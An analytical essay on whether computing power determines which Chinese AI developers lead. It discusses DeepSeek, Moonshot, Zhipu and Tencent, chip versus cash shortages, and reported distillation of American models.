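
Computing power alone does not decide which firms have the best models. DeepSeek overtook China's internet companies in January 2025, and within weeks Tencent, which had far more money and a large stock of Nvidia chips, added DeepSeek's R1 to its own chatbot. In 2026, Moonshot, which rents its computing power, released a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks.

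Zhipu also improved quickly during its shortage. In about eleven months to August 2026, its models rose from 32 to 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a score that combines several tests. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* cites industry insiders who credit the company's talent and engineering rather than massive computing power. The government has an interest in praising a local company, but the scores show that a developer can improve quickly with limited hardware.

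These examples are weaker evidence against the importance of chips than they seem, because a company's total computing power is a poor measure of what its researchers can use. ByteDance probably has at least ten times as much computing power as DeepSeek, but it uses much of that to recommend videos and serve customers. If only a tenth went to developing language models, the two firms' researchers might have similar amounts. No Chinese firm publishes the share of its computing power that it uses to develop language models.

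DeepSeek was also never short of chips by start-up standards. It had 10,000 A100s before most of its competitors existed, and it trained V3 on a cluster that few other start-ups could have afforded. Its success suggests that a very good team with enough chips can beat an average team with many more, but DeepSeek might still gain from having more chips.

Success also helps firms get chips, so a link between computing power and rank would not prove that the chips came first. DeepSeek's popular models gave Huawei a reason to work closely with it, and Moonshot's gave investors a reason to provide $3.5 billion. Talented researchers also prefer to work where they can run large experiments. Comparing firms at a single moment cannot separate these effects.

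A shortage of chips is easier to tell apart from a shortage of money. Zhipu ran out of capacity soon after raising billions of yuan, and Tencent cut its capital spending in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. The distinction became less clear in 2026, when Tencent's capital spending for July to September rose more than sixfold from a year earlier, to 81 billion yuan. The company went from 58 billion yuan in net cash to 14 billion in net debt in one quarter. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Mitchell expects the company's cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027. Even a very rich firm may eventually have to choose between buying more chips and protecting its finances.

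Distillation makes the comparison even harder. In September Anthropic said it suspected that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were for distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that K3's abilities came from distillation, but Reuters' sources say it has since turned to Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to distil. The more these firms relied on distillation, the more their results overstate what they could achieve with their own chips and researchers. American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as Washington limited rented computing power, so if GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 came late, the delay alone would not show which measure had done more harm.
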